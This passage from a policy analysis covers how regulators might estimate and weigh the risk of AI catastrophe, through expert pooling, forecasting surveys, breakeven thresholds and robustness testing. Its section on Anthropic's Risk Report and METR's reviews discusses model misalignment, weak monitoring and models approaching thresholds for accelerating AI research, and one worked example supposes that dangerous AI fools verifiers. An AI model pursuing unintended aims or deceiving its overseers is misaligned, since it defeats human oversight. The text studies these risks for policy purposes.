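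In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. But he warned that means mislead when the inputs span several orders of magnitude, and preferred to stress that the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. That is useful to someone who wants to know whether the risk is probably low. An agency comparing expected costs and benefits also has to count the less likely cases in which the risk is high, and the mean includes them.

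All of these methods assume that the experts meant the same thing by their numbers. Lohn suspects that they often don't, and would have each expert divide 100% among certainty that the catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If both experts assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined confidence in catastrophe is 32%, since each has some evidence for it and neither has any against. If both assign the remainder to certainty that the catastrophe won't happen, it is 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst handles the conflict between them.

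The 4% figure assumes even odds of catastrophe before the experts' answers are considered, so an answer of 15% counts as evidence against catastrophe. If the analyst started from a background chance of 1 in 1,000, the same two answers would be strong evidence for catastrophe, and combining them as independent findings would give about 98%. Real experts on AI share most of their evidence, so an agency should almost never combine their answers as if they were independent.

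Lohn advises asking each expert two more things: how strong the evidence for the catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is. An agency can't calculate a net benefit from the answers, and Lohn concedes that they are also attempts to quantify the unknowable. But they would show whether the expert who gave the agency a 5% estimate has found worrying evidence or just little evidence that is reassuring.

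Whatever method it uses, the agency should report the individual estimates and their range beside the pooled figure. If all three experts in the example had said 1.7%, the arithmetic mean would have been the same, so a reader who saw only the mean could not tell whether the experts agreed or gave estimates that differed by a factor of 5,000.

### What forecasters say about AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, began the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to make the two sides persuade each other. AI experts spent months exchanging arguments with superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, report that the median AI expert ended up putting the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the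 median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for successful persuasion.

The institute then brought together a smaller group of sceptical and concerned experts to find out why. Lohn recounts that the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.1% and the concerned experts put it at 25%. The concerned experts gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving others to extinction. The sceptics thought that sweeping changes usually happen slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. They disagreed about what counts as evidence, so another round of discussion was unlikely to settle the matter. Lohn shows that the two groups could even have had the same evidence for catastrophe. Given the same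 very small amount of evidence for it, someone with half of the possible evidence against it would say 0.1%, while someone with almost none against it could say 25%.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from a survey of its standing panel in May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance that AI causes a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, so that AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work, the figures are 1% and 10%. For a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert gave a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

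An agency can't use any of these figures directly as its baseline probability. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the expert figures for the larger catastrophe come to between 1 in 3,700 and 1 in 700 a year, and the 62% for the smaller event comes to about 4% a year. The catastrophe in the worked example, with 100,000 deaths, lies between the two in size, so its annual probability should lie between 1 in 3,700 and 4%. At the lower end the verification rule would lose about $970 million a year, and at the upper end it would gain about $3 billion. The real panel's estimates, much like those of the three invented experts, therefore leave the agency unsure whether the rule would have a net benefit. The calculation is also rough, because the risk is unlikely to be the same every year and a panel's median answers to different questions may not be consistent with each other.

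The baseline an agency needs is the chance of catastrophe if it issues no rule, but forecasters normally factor in the rules they expect governments to make. Some of the institute's panellists gave low figures because they thought smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The same panel saw a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system by 2030. An agency that used such a forecast to show that no rule was needed would be relying on the effects of the rule it had rejected.

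The largest survey of AI researchers is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts has run four times. Its biggest round, in 2023, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. The median chance they gave to AI causing human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5%. Other respondents were asked about the chance of such an outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so wording alone can move these medians by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that researchers who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead author attributes much of the criticism to misunderstandings of the method. A larger sample reduces random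 error, but it can't correct a belief that most of the field shares without good grounds.

### The case for leaving the numbers out

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not use any of these figures. They recognise three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction from AI has no comparable precedents. The second is to calculate from a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit by using physics and data on thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of AI development and human response. The third is personal judgment, which they describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

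Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good forecasting record is little reason to trust someone's estimates of rare risks. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. Another knows it too but never gives a probability below 1%, and so overstates every risk rarer than that. If each forecasts a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster scored better on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. It would take about a trillion on the Brier score, another standard measure.

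The number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart depends heavily on how the test is set up. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with probabilities below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. If the test contained only such rare events, about 1,000 would be enough. Researchers could therefore find out who exaggerates rare but familiar risks, such as bank failures or dam collapses. The harder problem is that skill at judging past cases, such as dams, may tell us little about skill at judging AI.

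Their argument also rests on legitimacy. A government that imposes large costs on some people owes them reasons, and "a forecaster with a good record said 5%" isn't much of a reason. They also suspect the estimates are too high, since people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it or forecast it. They recommend that governments adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and use forecasts for more measurable things, such as AI's economic effects.

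A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty applies to both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development partly because they think these would probably increase the danger, which is itself a judgment about an unmeasured risk. Defenders of forecasting add that a stated number lets other people see where they disagree and later hold the forecaster to account, which a phrase like "a serious concern" does not. Phillips-Robins would say that an agency that leaves the number out is still betting on how large the risk is.

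The legitimacy objection is the strongest part of the case, and its force depends on what the government wants to do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about limits on AI development and the open release of models. A reporting rule that costs $50 million a year is much less burdensome, so it needs less justification. Their preferred test would still reject both rules in the worked example, since neither is worth its cost if the risk is negligible. An agency that adopted the test would have to acknowledge that choice openly, because it would in effect be dismissing the two experts with higher estimates. Phillips-Robins offers a more usable compromise, in which agencies estimate the probability but distrust any case built on small chances of enormous losses unless they can also defend it in words.

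### Good records on a different question

Forecasters do have a track record on how fast AI improves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. In the December 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class, among the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

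The record is less one-sided over other periods and questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares another survey's predictions with results at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasts were also about right for a test of AI research skills, but 20 percentage points too low for one on cybersecurity.

Todd's findings weaken one common reason for preferring the lower estimates of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if anyone's figures deserved weight, the forecasting specialists' did, because specialists generally predict more accurately than subject experts. Subject experts have since predicted AI progress more accurately than the specialists. The findings also make the 2026 panel's rapid scenario more plausible, and the panel's median risk by 2100 is five times higher in that scenario than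 in the slow one. An agency could reasonably move some weight from the 2% estimate towards the 10% estimate.

This record would be no evidence that the 10% itself was right. A catastrophe requires not only AI capable of causing one, but also that the AI fails or is misused and that companies and governments don't stop it in time. Someone who extrapolates benchmark scores well has shown skill only at predicting the first of these. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a detailed 2021 forecast of 2026 and finds that its technical predictions mostly came true, while its political and cultural ones mostly failed. For example, it correctly predicted chatbots that reason in written notes and then act as agents, but it also predicted an internet split along ideological lines, which didn't happen.

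Agencies may soon be able to buy forecasts cheaply. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but researchers don't yet know how far that skill extends to unusual ones. One open problem is conditional forecasting, or estimating how one event would change the chance of another, which impact analyses need. The risk-reduction share in the worked example is the difference between two conditional forecasts, one with the verification rule and one without it. A good record of forecasting elections is little evidence that either would be accurate.

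### When experts agree that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the dangers of the AI developer's own models, including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument about misalignment is a chain of claims stated in words, for instance that expected harm from known misalignment is "low" and that severe misalignment nobody has noticed is "very unlikely".

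METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' capabilities, and little to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

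This is Keynes's distinction between a probability and the weight of evidence behind it, and an agency needs to record both. It would also need to turn "low" into a number, because the hypothetical experts who said 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 could both call the risk low, and perhaps so could one who said 1 in 100. Small percentages cause similar confusion. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%.

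The reason for METR's agreement affects how long the estimate stays valid. A judgment that models are safe because they can't yet do much harm stops holding as they improve, so an agency shouldn't keep using it as the baseline for a rule that will run for years. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similarly divided verdict on the danger from AI that speeds up AI research. It judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low, but found that they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

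The October review also falls short of a structured elicitation. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more access for its November work, but it disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other developers. To test the reviewers' judgment, an agency would need the power to see that evidence. It would also have trouble putting the evidence in the public rulemaking record, where the experts who disagree could examine it.

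## Breakeven analysis: how likely the catastrophe must be

An agency that can't settle its experts' dispute can use breakeven analysis to calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. The agency needs only the rule's cost, the size of the loss and the share of the risk that the rule removes.

### The formula and the curve

The verification rule breaks even when its expected benefit equals its cost, or r × p × L = C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives

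Breakeven p = C / (r × L).

The rule costs $1 billion a year and removes 10% of the risk of a $1 trillion loss, so it breaks even if the annual probability of the catastrophe is $1 billion divided by $100 billion, or 1%. Two of the experts put the probability below that figure, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the third puts it above, at 5%. Officials still have to decide whether the probability is above or below 1%, because the calculation doesn't estimate it.

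The verification rule's expected benefits range from $1 million to $5 billion a year across the three experts' estimates. All three would have supported the rule if it had cost less than $1 million a year and rejected it if it had cost more than $5 billion. At any cost in between, at least one of them would disagree with the others.

The 1% figure also depends on r, the share of the risk that the rule would remove, which nobody has measured. An analysis should therefore show the breakeven probability as a curve across values of r rather than as a single threshold.

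| Share of the risk removed (r) | Breakeven probability (p) | Experts whose estimate reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | The middle one (exactly) and the highest |
| 50% | 0.2% | The highest |
| 10% | 1% | The highest |
| 2% | 5% | The highest (exactly) |
| 1% | 10% | None |

The threshold varies widely, but the experts' advice stays the same over most of the curve. If the rule removes at least 2% but less than 100% of the risk, only the expert with the highest probability estimate has a reason to support it. If it removes less than 2%, none of them does. With these three experts, the agency can therefore use a rough estimate of r as long as it has good grounds for thinking that r is above 2%.

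Officials who are unsure of both the probability of catastrophe and the share of the risk a rule would remove also have to check whether the two are correlated. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous, with a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe, or fairly safe, with a 0.1% chance. Suppose too that dangerous AI is better at fooling verifiers, so the rule removes only 2% of the risk in the first case but 18% in the second. The rule's yearly benefit is then $1 billion in the dangerous case and $180 million in the safe one. The average is $590 million, which is less than the rule's $1 billion cost. Multiplying the average probability of 2.55% by the average reduction of 10% would instead give a benefit of $2.55 billion, and the rule would wrongly appear to clear the 1% threshold.

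### When a threshold is enough

Sunstein (2014) gives the fullest defence of the method in *The Limits of Quantification*. He says that such problems often came up when he ran OIRA, and points out that people use breakeven analysis informally all the time. For example, a property company that needs $800 a month from each flat can invest without forecasting its own rents if it knows that worse flats nearby rent for $900. The $900 is a lower bound on its income per flat, and it is above the breakeven point. Sunstein thinks that agencies often rely on such a bound without saying so, and he wants them to state it.

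Sunstein's 2024 essay gives a regulatory version. A cybersecurity rule costs $100 million, and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, though analysts can't say where in that range. The agency should issue the rule because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. The same reasoning can count against regulation. If a new technology would do $500 million of harm and between $600 million and $500 billion of good, a ban would be a mistake.

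He contrasts these examples with one in which nothing bounds the uncertainty. A technology offers $900 million in benefits but could cause a wide range of exceptionally serious harms, and nobody can assign a probability to any of them. An analyst could still calculate how likely a given harm would have to be to outweigh the benefits, but would have nothing to compare the answer with.

Sunstein concludes that breakeven analysis can give regulators a reasonable way to proceed as long as the uncertainty is bounded. The worked example suggests that the breakeven threshold must also fall outside the bounds. Even firm bounds of 1 in 100,000 and 5% would leave the agency unable to decide, because the threshold is between them.

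When there are no useful bounds, Sunstein suggests that the agency compare the harm with others that already have a dollar value, so that it does not, for instance, value an injury above a death. If that fails, the agency can offer what he calls a conditional justification, which states the assumptions under which the rule would be worth its cost and leaves readers to judge them. He accepts that this may not settle the decision.

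Sunstein's *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2015) applies the method to financial crises, which, like an AI catastrophe, are rare and very costly. If a rule costs up to $2 billion and a crisis would cost at least $150 billion, the rule has to lower the chance of a crisis by 1 in 75, or about 1.3 percentage points. If the crisis would cost at most $20 billion, a $2 billion rule would need a 1 in 10 chance of averting it, and an agency that found this implausible should drop the rule.

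He also says that the first rule passes if it reduces the risk "by one percent", which is slightly too little at the lowest estimate of the loss. A larger problem is that the wording is ambiguous. Reducing the chance of a $150 billion crisis by one percentage point is worth $1.5 billion, but reducing a 5% chance by one percent lowers it by only 0.05 percentage points, which is worth $75 million. The formula above avoids this confusion by keeping p and r separate.

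Some critics doubt that regulators could ever know whether a single rule lowers the chance of a crisis by 1 in 75. In *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein concedes that breakeven analysis may be impossible for some rules. He considers five fallbacks, ranging from a presumption against regulating to the equivalent of a coin toss, and finds problems with all of them. The presumption, for example, makes little sense if the benefits of regulating could be very large.

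### How agencies have used it

The appendix to Sunstein's 2014 article lists about two dozen federal rules from 2009 to 2013, most of them with a breakeven calculation. Many concern terrorism, where agencies know roughly what an attack would cost but not how often to expect one.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) published a later example in its 2016 rule on body scanners at US airports, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*. The table compares it with three of the earlier ones.

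| Rule | Yearly cost | Assumed loss | Result needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport body scanners (2016) | $204.6 million | $1.1 billion to $4.8 billion per airliner destroyed | One attack averted every 5.25 to 23.5 years |
| Identity-card readers at ports (2013) | $26.5 million | $3.47 billion per attack | One attack averted every 130.9 years |
| Controls on ammonium nitrate sales (2011) | $95.5 million | $1.35 billion per attack | One attack averted every 14.1 years |
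| Standards against prison rape (2012) | $468.5 million | $310,000 to $480,000 per adult victim, $675,000 per juvenile | 1,671 fewer victims a year |

For the terrorism rules, the agencies divided the loss by the yearly cost to get the number of years between averted attacks. The equivalent for the verification rule is one averted catastrophe every 1,000 years. This figure is easy to grasp, but it combines p and r. On TSA's figures for the smallest airliner, the scanners must avert one attack every 5.25 years to break even. If they stop half the bombers who would otherwise succeed, a bomber would have to succeed about every two and a half years without them.

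TSA had been using scanners since 2008 and proposed the rule in 2013 only because a court had ordered it to take public comment. At least part of its analysis of how much scanners reduce the risk was classified. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, objected that the public needed some statement of the reduction or, "at a minimum, a break-even analysis". TSA added one to the final rule.

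TSA assumed that a bomber would destroy one of five common types of airliner and kill everyone aboard. It also counted the cost of the aircraft and the emergency response, but left out wider losses, such as the damage to the economy if people became afraid to fly. For that reason, it said that it had underestimated the benefits. To support the rule, TSA cited the scanners' ability to find non-metallic explosives, which metal detectors miss and which an attacker had tried to use on an airliner on Christmas Day 2009. TSA also thought it "reasonable to assume" that scanners deter attackers.

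*Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart 2013), a critical comment on the proposal for the libertarian Cato Institute, had already reached the opposite conclusion. It cited independent studies which found that scanners reduce risk far too little to justify their cost, even if the machines work. Both sides could accept TSA's threshold and still disagree about whether the scanners meet it.

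The Department of Homeland Security based the loss in its ammonium nitrate proposal on the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people. To break even, the rule had to avert one such attack every 14.1 years. The proposal came sixteen years after the bombing, and one attack in sixteen years is slightly below that rate. This record is very thin, but it suggests that the rule would have fallen just short even if it had been certain to stop the bombing.

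Agencies can defend a breakeven analysis more easily when they know how often the harm occurs, because then only r is in doubt. A 2011 rule on loading hazardous materials into tank trucks had to prevent about 40% of the relevant accidents to break even. According to the passage Sunstein quotes, the agency called 40% reasonable, citing published studies, expert judgment, and the fact that it had counted only accidents involving largely preventable human error, such as overfilling a tank. Readers can test that argument, but the AI agency would need a record of catastrophes to make a similar one for the verification rule.

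### Stating a threshold and meeting it

An agency can calculate a threshold and declare that a rule meets it simply because the threshold looks low. In 2009 the Food and Drug Administration required new warnings on common painkillers. The warnings had to prevent about two deaths a year to be worth their cost. The agency admitted that it lacked the evidence to predict their effect, then concluded that the benefits outweighed the costs "if we assume only a 2 percent reduction" in illnesses and deaths. It had no evidence for 2% or any other figure, though the word "only" makes the assumption sound cautious. Sunstein similarly argues that the Justice Department, which noted that 1,671 victims were less than 1% of the total, should also have explained why it expected its prison standards to protect at least that many.

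Agencies can also make a threshold look small by choosing a small unit. In a rule on wheelchair access to toilets, the Justice Department calculated that one requirement would break even if users valued their added safety, independence and dignity at just under 5 cents a visit, and another at about $2.20 a visit. Sunstein thinks this is misleading, since an employee who goes twice a day for 300 days at $2 a visit would have to value access at $1,200 a year. The AI agency would also be tempted to state its threshold as one averted catastrophe in 1,000 years, which sounds modest. If the rule removes a tenth of the risk, that threshold implies a nearly 10% chance that, without the rule, AI will kill 100,000 people within the next ten years. The agency should publish both figures.

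Defenders of the method reply that a stated threshold is at least definite enough for critics to attack and for the agency to check later. Checking is much easier for prisons than for terrorism, because researchers can survey prisoners before and after the standards take effect. TSA quotes two RAND analysts who argue that a radiation detector could be worth its cost without ever finding a weapon, because it might deter smugglers. They are right, but a deterred attack leaves no record, so nobody can confirm that a rule is averting one attack every few years. Confirming that a rule was averting one catastrophe every 1,000 years would be harder still. The AI agency could check only some of the steps in its reasoning, such as how often verifiers find a serious fault that the developer had missed.

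*Breaking Bad?* (Farber 2014), a reply to the lecture version of Sunstein's article, makes the more basic objection that nobody had shown that officials make better decisions with breakeven analysis than without it. Sunstein cited no follow-up studies of whether benefits had passed the threshold, and no experiments comparing the method with others. Farber notes that the case for this quantitative method is itself entirely qualitative. The objection is fair, but Farber has no such evidence for his preferred alternatives either, and the calculation takes an agency almost no extra work once it has estimated the cost and the loss.

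### Probably below the threshold

A threshold can also lead officials to ask the wrong question. An official who is told that the verification rule breaks even at 1% might ask whether the probability is more likely than not to be above 1%. Two of the three experts put it well below, so the official would reject the rule. But the mean of the three estimates, weighted equally, is 1.7%, so the rule passes even though the true figure is probably below the threshold. Farber warns against this mistake because a small chance that the harm is far above the breakeven point can outweigh a large chance that it is somewhat below.

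Farber expects agencies to make the mistake often, because they are bad at imagining disasters. Before September 2001, for example, they had not anticipated that terrorists would use airliners as weapons. Officials who have approved similar projects for years without an accident come to treat the risk as zero. Groups discourage dissent, and people tend to risk a large loss rather than pay a definite cost to avoid it. Farber also worries that officials who have set an upper bound on a risk will ignore everything beyond it.

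Some agencies have reasons to err in the other direction. The Mercatus Center's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* accused TSA of writing its analysis to justify scanners it had already adopted. An agency in that position is unlikely to underestimate how many attacks the scanners prevent. Both biases would distort any method that relies on officials' estimates, and Farber admits that some distortion may be inevitable. The AI agency could reduce it by comparing the threshold with the average of outside experts' estimates, and by reporting the weight the highest estimate must receive for the rule to pass, about 19%.

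### Which disaster, and which rule gets the credit

The choice of disaster can change the result more than any other step. TSA's threshold varies by a factor of more than four depending on whether the bomber boards a Boeing 737 or an Airbus A380. The Coast Guard's *Cybersecurity in the Marine Transportation System* (2025), a rule for ships and ports, costs $138.7 million a year. Its summary describes the benefits in words, such as a lower risk of cyber incidents and supply chain disruption, but readers can calculate their own thresholds from the cost. The rule would break even if it prevented a $1 billion incident about every seven years or a $10 billion incident about every 72 years.

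An agency could therefore lower its threshold by assuming a worse disaster. If the AI catastrophe killed a million people instead of 100,000, the verification rule would break even at 0.1% instead of 1%. But the rule is no easier to justify unless the larger catastrophe is more than a tenth as likely as the smaller one. The probability and the loss must describe the same event, and officials who have just read a frightening scenario may still be thinking of the probability of a milder one. The best remedy is to publish thresholds for several sizes of loss, each defined precisely enough for experts to estimate its probability.

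Analyzing rules separately can also obscure how many catastrophes they must avert in total to break even. According to Sunstein's appendix, TSA's 2009 rule on air cargo needed to avert one attack every 2.6 years. If body scanners need to avert one every 5.25 years, the two rules together must avert one about every 21 months. Each figure may look plausible alone, but an official who sees the total might doubt that terrorists would attack American airliners so often.

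The problem is worse when several rules address the same disaster. Suppose the yearly chance of the AI catastrophe is 2%, and an agency is considering ten rules that each cost $1 billion and each remove a tenth of whatever risk remains. All ten pass if the agency judges each against the 2% baseline. But each rule leaves less risk for the next to remove. After seven rules the chance has fallen to 0.96%, which is below the threshold, so the last three would cost more than they were worth. The formula gives the right answer if the agency recalculates the baseline after each rule, but that is difficult when different agencies write the rules or when companies take precautions of their own.

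### Passing the test and being the best option

Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to choose the option with the greatest net benefits, but a breakeven test shows only whether a rule is better than nothing. Several commenters urged the Justice Department to make its proposed prison standards stricter because they had passed the breakeven test so easily. The department refused, partly because some states might ignore stricter standards. Farber finds that reasoning dubious, because a state that ignored the standards would lose the benefits but also avoid the costs. He thinks breakeven analysis made the refusal easier by presenting the decision as a choice between the proposal and no rule at all.

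In the worked example, the reporting rule costs $50 million and removes 2% of the risk, so it breaks even at a probability of 0.25%. That is a quarter of the verification rule's threshold, but the thresholds alone don't show which rule is better. To compare the rules, the agency has to weigh the extra cost of verification against the extra risk it removes. Verification costs $950 million a year more and removes a further 8% of the risk, so the upgrade breaks even at $950 million divided by $80 billion, or about 1.19%.

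| Baseline probability (p) | Option with the greatest net benefit |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25% | Neither rule |
| 0.25% to 1.19% | Reporting rule |
| Above 1.19% | Verification rule |

At a probability of 1.1%, the verification rule would have net benefits of $100 million a year, but the reporting rule would have net benefits of $170 million. An agency that tested only the verification rule would approve it without noticing that the reporting rule was better. Calculating two thresholds also lets officials ask the experts a more useful question. None of the three experts gave an estimate between the thresholds. The geometric mean and the median of their estimates fall below that range and the arithmetic mean falls above it, so the case for the reporting rule depends on officials settling on a probability within it.

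When experts still disagree about whether the probability exceeds the breakeven threshold, Farber would look to the statute for a tiebreaker. The Prison Rape Elimination Act, for example, calls for "zero tolerance", which suggests to him that officials should resolve doubts in favour of protecting prisoners. If the statute gives no guidance, he thinks officials could follow the president's publicly stated approach to regulation, whether that is caution about hazards or suspicion of government. Voters can hold a president responsible for that choice. Farber fears that a breakeven figure could let officials make the same choice while presenting it as the result of a calculation.

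## Scenarios and robustness: testing a rule against many futures

Breakeven thresholds show how the choice between rules depends on one or two uncertain numbers. But a rule's results depend on many more, and it can fail because of a combination of circumstances that no single threshold reveals. Analysts look for such failures using several methods that people often confuse. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts change one input at a time. In a scenario analysis, they write a few coherent stories about the future, in which many inputs change together for stated reasons, and work out how the rule would fare in each. In a robustness analysis, they have a computer try hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs, then search the results for the conditions that make the rule fail.

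In 2005 the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, adopted a 25-year plan that took no account of climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them it cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. The plan did badly only when three of the six uncertain factors were unfavourable together: less rain, less of that rain soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water. An analyst who varied one input at a time could therefore easily have missed the problem.

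Robustness analysis, like the Monte Carlo simulation that OMB recommends, involves running a model many times. But a Monte Carlo analyst must assign probabilities to each input's values before starting, while an analyst testing robustness can wait until they know which inputs affect the choice.

### Robust Decision Making, step by step

RAND calls its version Robust Decision Making. It works as a loop:

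1. Officials and other interested parties list the policies they are considering, the uncertain factors, and the outcomes they care about. Analysts build or borrow a model that connects them.
2. The analysts run each policy through the model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions. Each set is one "future".
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate the futures in which a policy fails from those in which it succeeds.
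4. Officials decide whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about, and whether a remedy would be worth its cost.
5. If it would, they redesign the policy and run the tests again.

Analysts stop when they find a robust option, one that performs acceptably across many plausible futures even if it is the best in none. Someone has to define "acceptably", and Lempert (2014) points out in *Embedding (some) benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* that an agency can use the ordinary benefit-cost test, so that a rule succeeds in every future where its benefits exceed its costs. An agency could therefore use this method without abandoning Circular A-4.

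A good description of the conditions under which a rule fails covers most of the failures, includes few of the successes, and is short enough for an official to remember. Improving it in one respect often makes it worse in another.

### Terrorism insurance in 2007

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to bearing part of their losses from very large attacks. When the Act came up for renewal in 2007, legislators wanted to know whether it saved taxpayers money. Letting it lapse would end the government's payments to insurers, but it would also leave more owners uninsured, and Congress might feel obliged to compensate them after an attack.

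The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had no way to represent uncertainty about what a future Congress would do, so they assumed that it would pay the uninsured nothing and concluded that the Act would cost taxpayers money. RAND's researchers instead tried every level of compensation from 0 to 100%. They took estimates of the likelihood of attacks from a commercial risk-modelling firm, added an economic model of how insurers and their customers behave, and ran thousands of combinations of 17 uncertain inputs.

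Whether the Act saved taxpayers money depended mainly on the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, about twice those of September 11. The Act saved them money over a wide range of both. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two government offices would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any compensation above zero.

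RAND also used the results to look for improvements to the policy. *Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, 2007) compared the Act with letting it lapse and with extending it to make insurers cover nuclear, chemical and biological attacks as well. The extension did little good against those attacks and could harm the market for conventional cover. According to Claims Journal's *RAND Study Finds Taxpayers, Policyholders Benefit from Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (2007), RAND concluded that the extension would work if the government lowered the losses insurers must bear before it helps and gave them firmer assurance that they would owe nothing above the programme's $100 billion cap.

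Congress renewed the Act. By RAND's own account, its study contributed significantly to the debate, but Congress might have renewed the Act anyway. The study still relied on probabilities. It compared average yearly costs to taxpayers, which depend on how often attacks happen, and used the risk firm's estimates as a starting point. It showed that the firm's estimates could be substantially wrong without changing the answer.

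### A map for the two AI rules

The worked example is small enough to analyse by hand. If verification removes 10% of the risk, the boundaries between the options are at baseline probabilities of 0.25% and about 1.19%. The table shows the effect of changing only that 10% share, with the reporting rule's share kept at 2%.

| Share of the risk that verification removes | Neither rule is best | Reporting rule is best | Verification rule is best |
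|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 9.5% | Above 9.5% |
| 5% | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 3.17% | Above 3.17% |
| 10% | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 1.19% | Above 1.19% |
| 20% | Below 0.25% | 0.25% to 0.53% | Above 0.53% |
| 40% | Below 0.25% | Never | Above 0.25% |

If verification removes less than 3.9% of the risk, even the expert who puts the probability at 5% should prefer the reporting rule. If it removes 40% or more, the reporting rule is not the best choice at any probability.

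A reader who distrusts all three experts can still use this map, because it requires only a judgment about which region the probability falls in. With the original figures, the two boundaries correspond to chances of about 2.5% and about 11% that the catastrophe happens within ten years if the agency does nothing. Someone who opposes both rules has to claim that the ten-year chance is below 2.5%. Someone who is sure only that it is higher can rule out doing nothing without deciding which rule is better. If people also dispute how many would die, the agency can mark the boundaries as expected losses of $2.5 billion and $11.9 billion a year, because only the product of the probability and the loss affects which option is best.

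The agency can also use the map to look for a better rule. Verification loses to reporting at middling probabilities because of its high cost. Suppose the agency required verification only for each developer's most capable model, and that this halved the cost to $500 million while still removing 8% of the risk. The narrower rule would be the best option between 0.75% and 2.5%, replacing reporting in the lower part of that range and full verification in the upper part.

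Of the two original rules, the reporting rule looks more robust because it loses little if the risk is low. But if the true probability is 5%, an agency that chose reporting would give up $3.05 billion a year in net benefits. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the decision rule, and formal decision rules such as maximin and minimax regret treat it differently.

### How the choice of futures brings probabilities back

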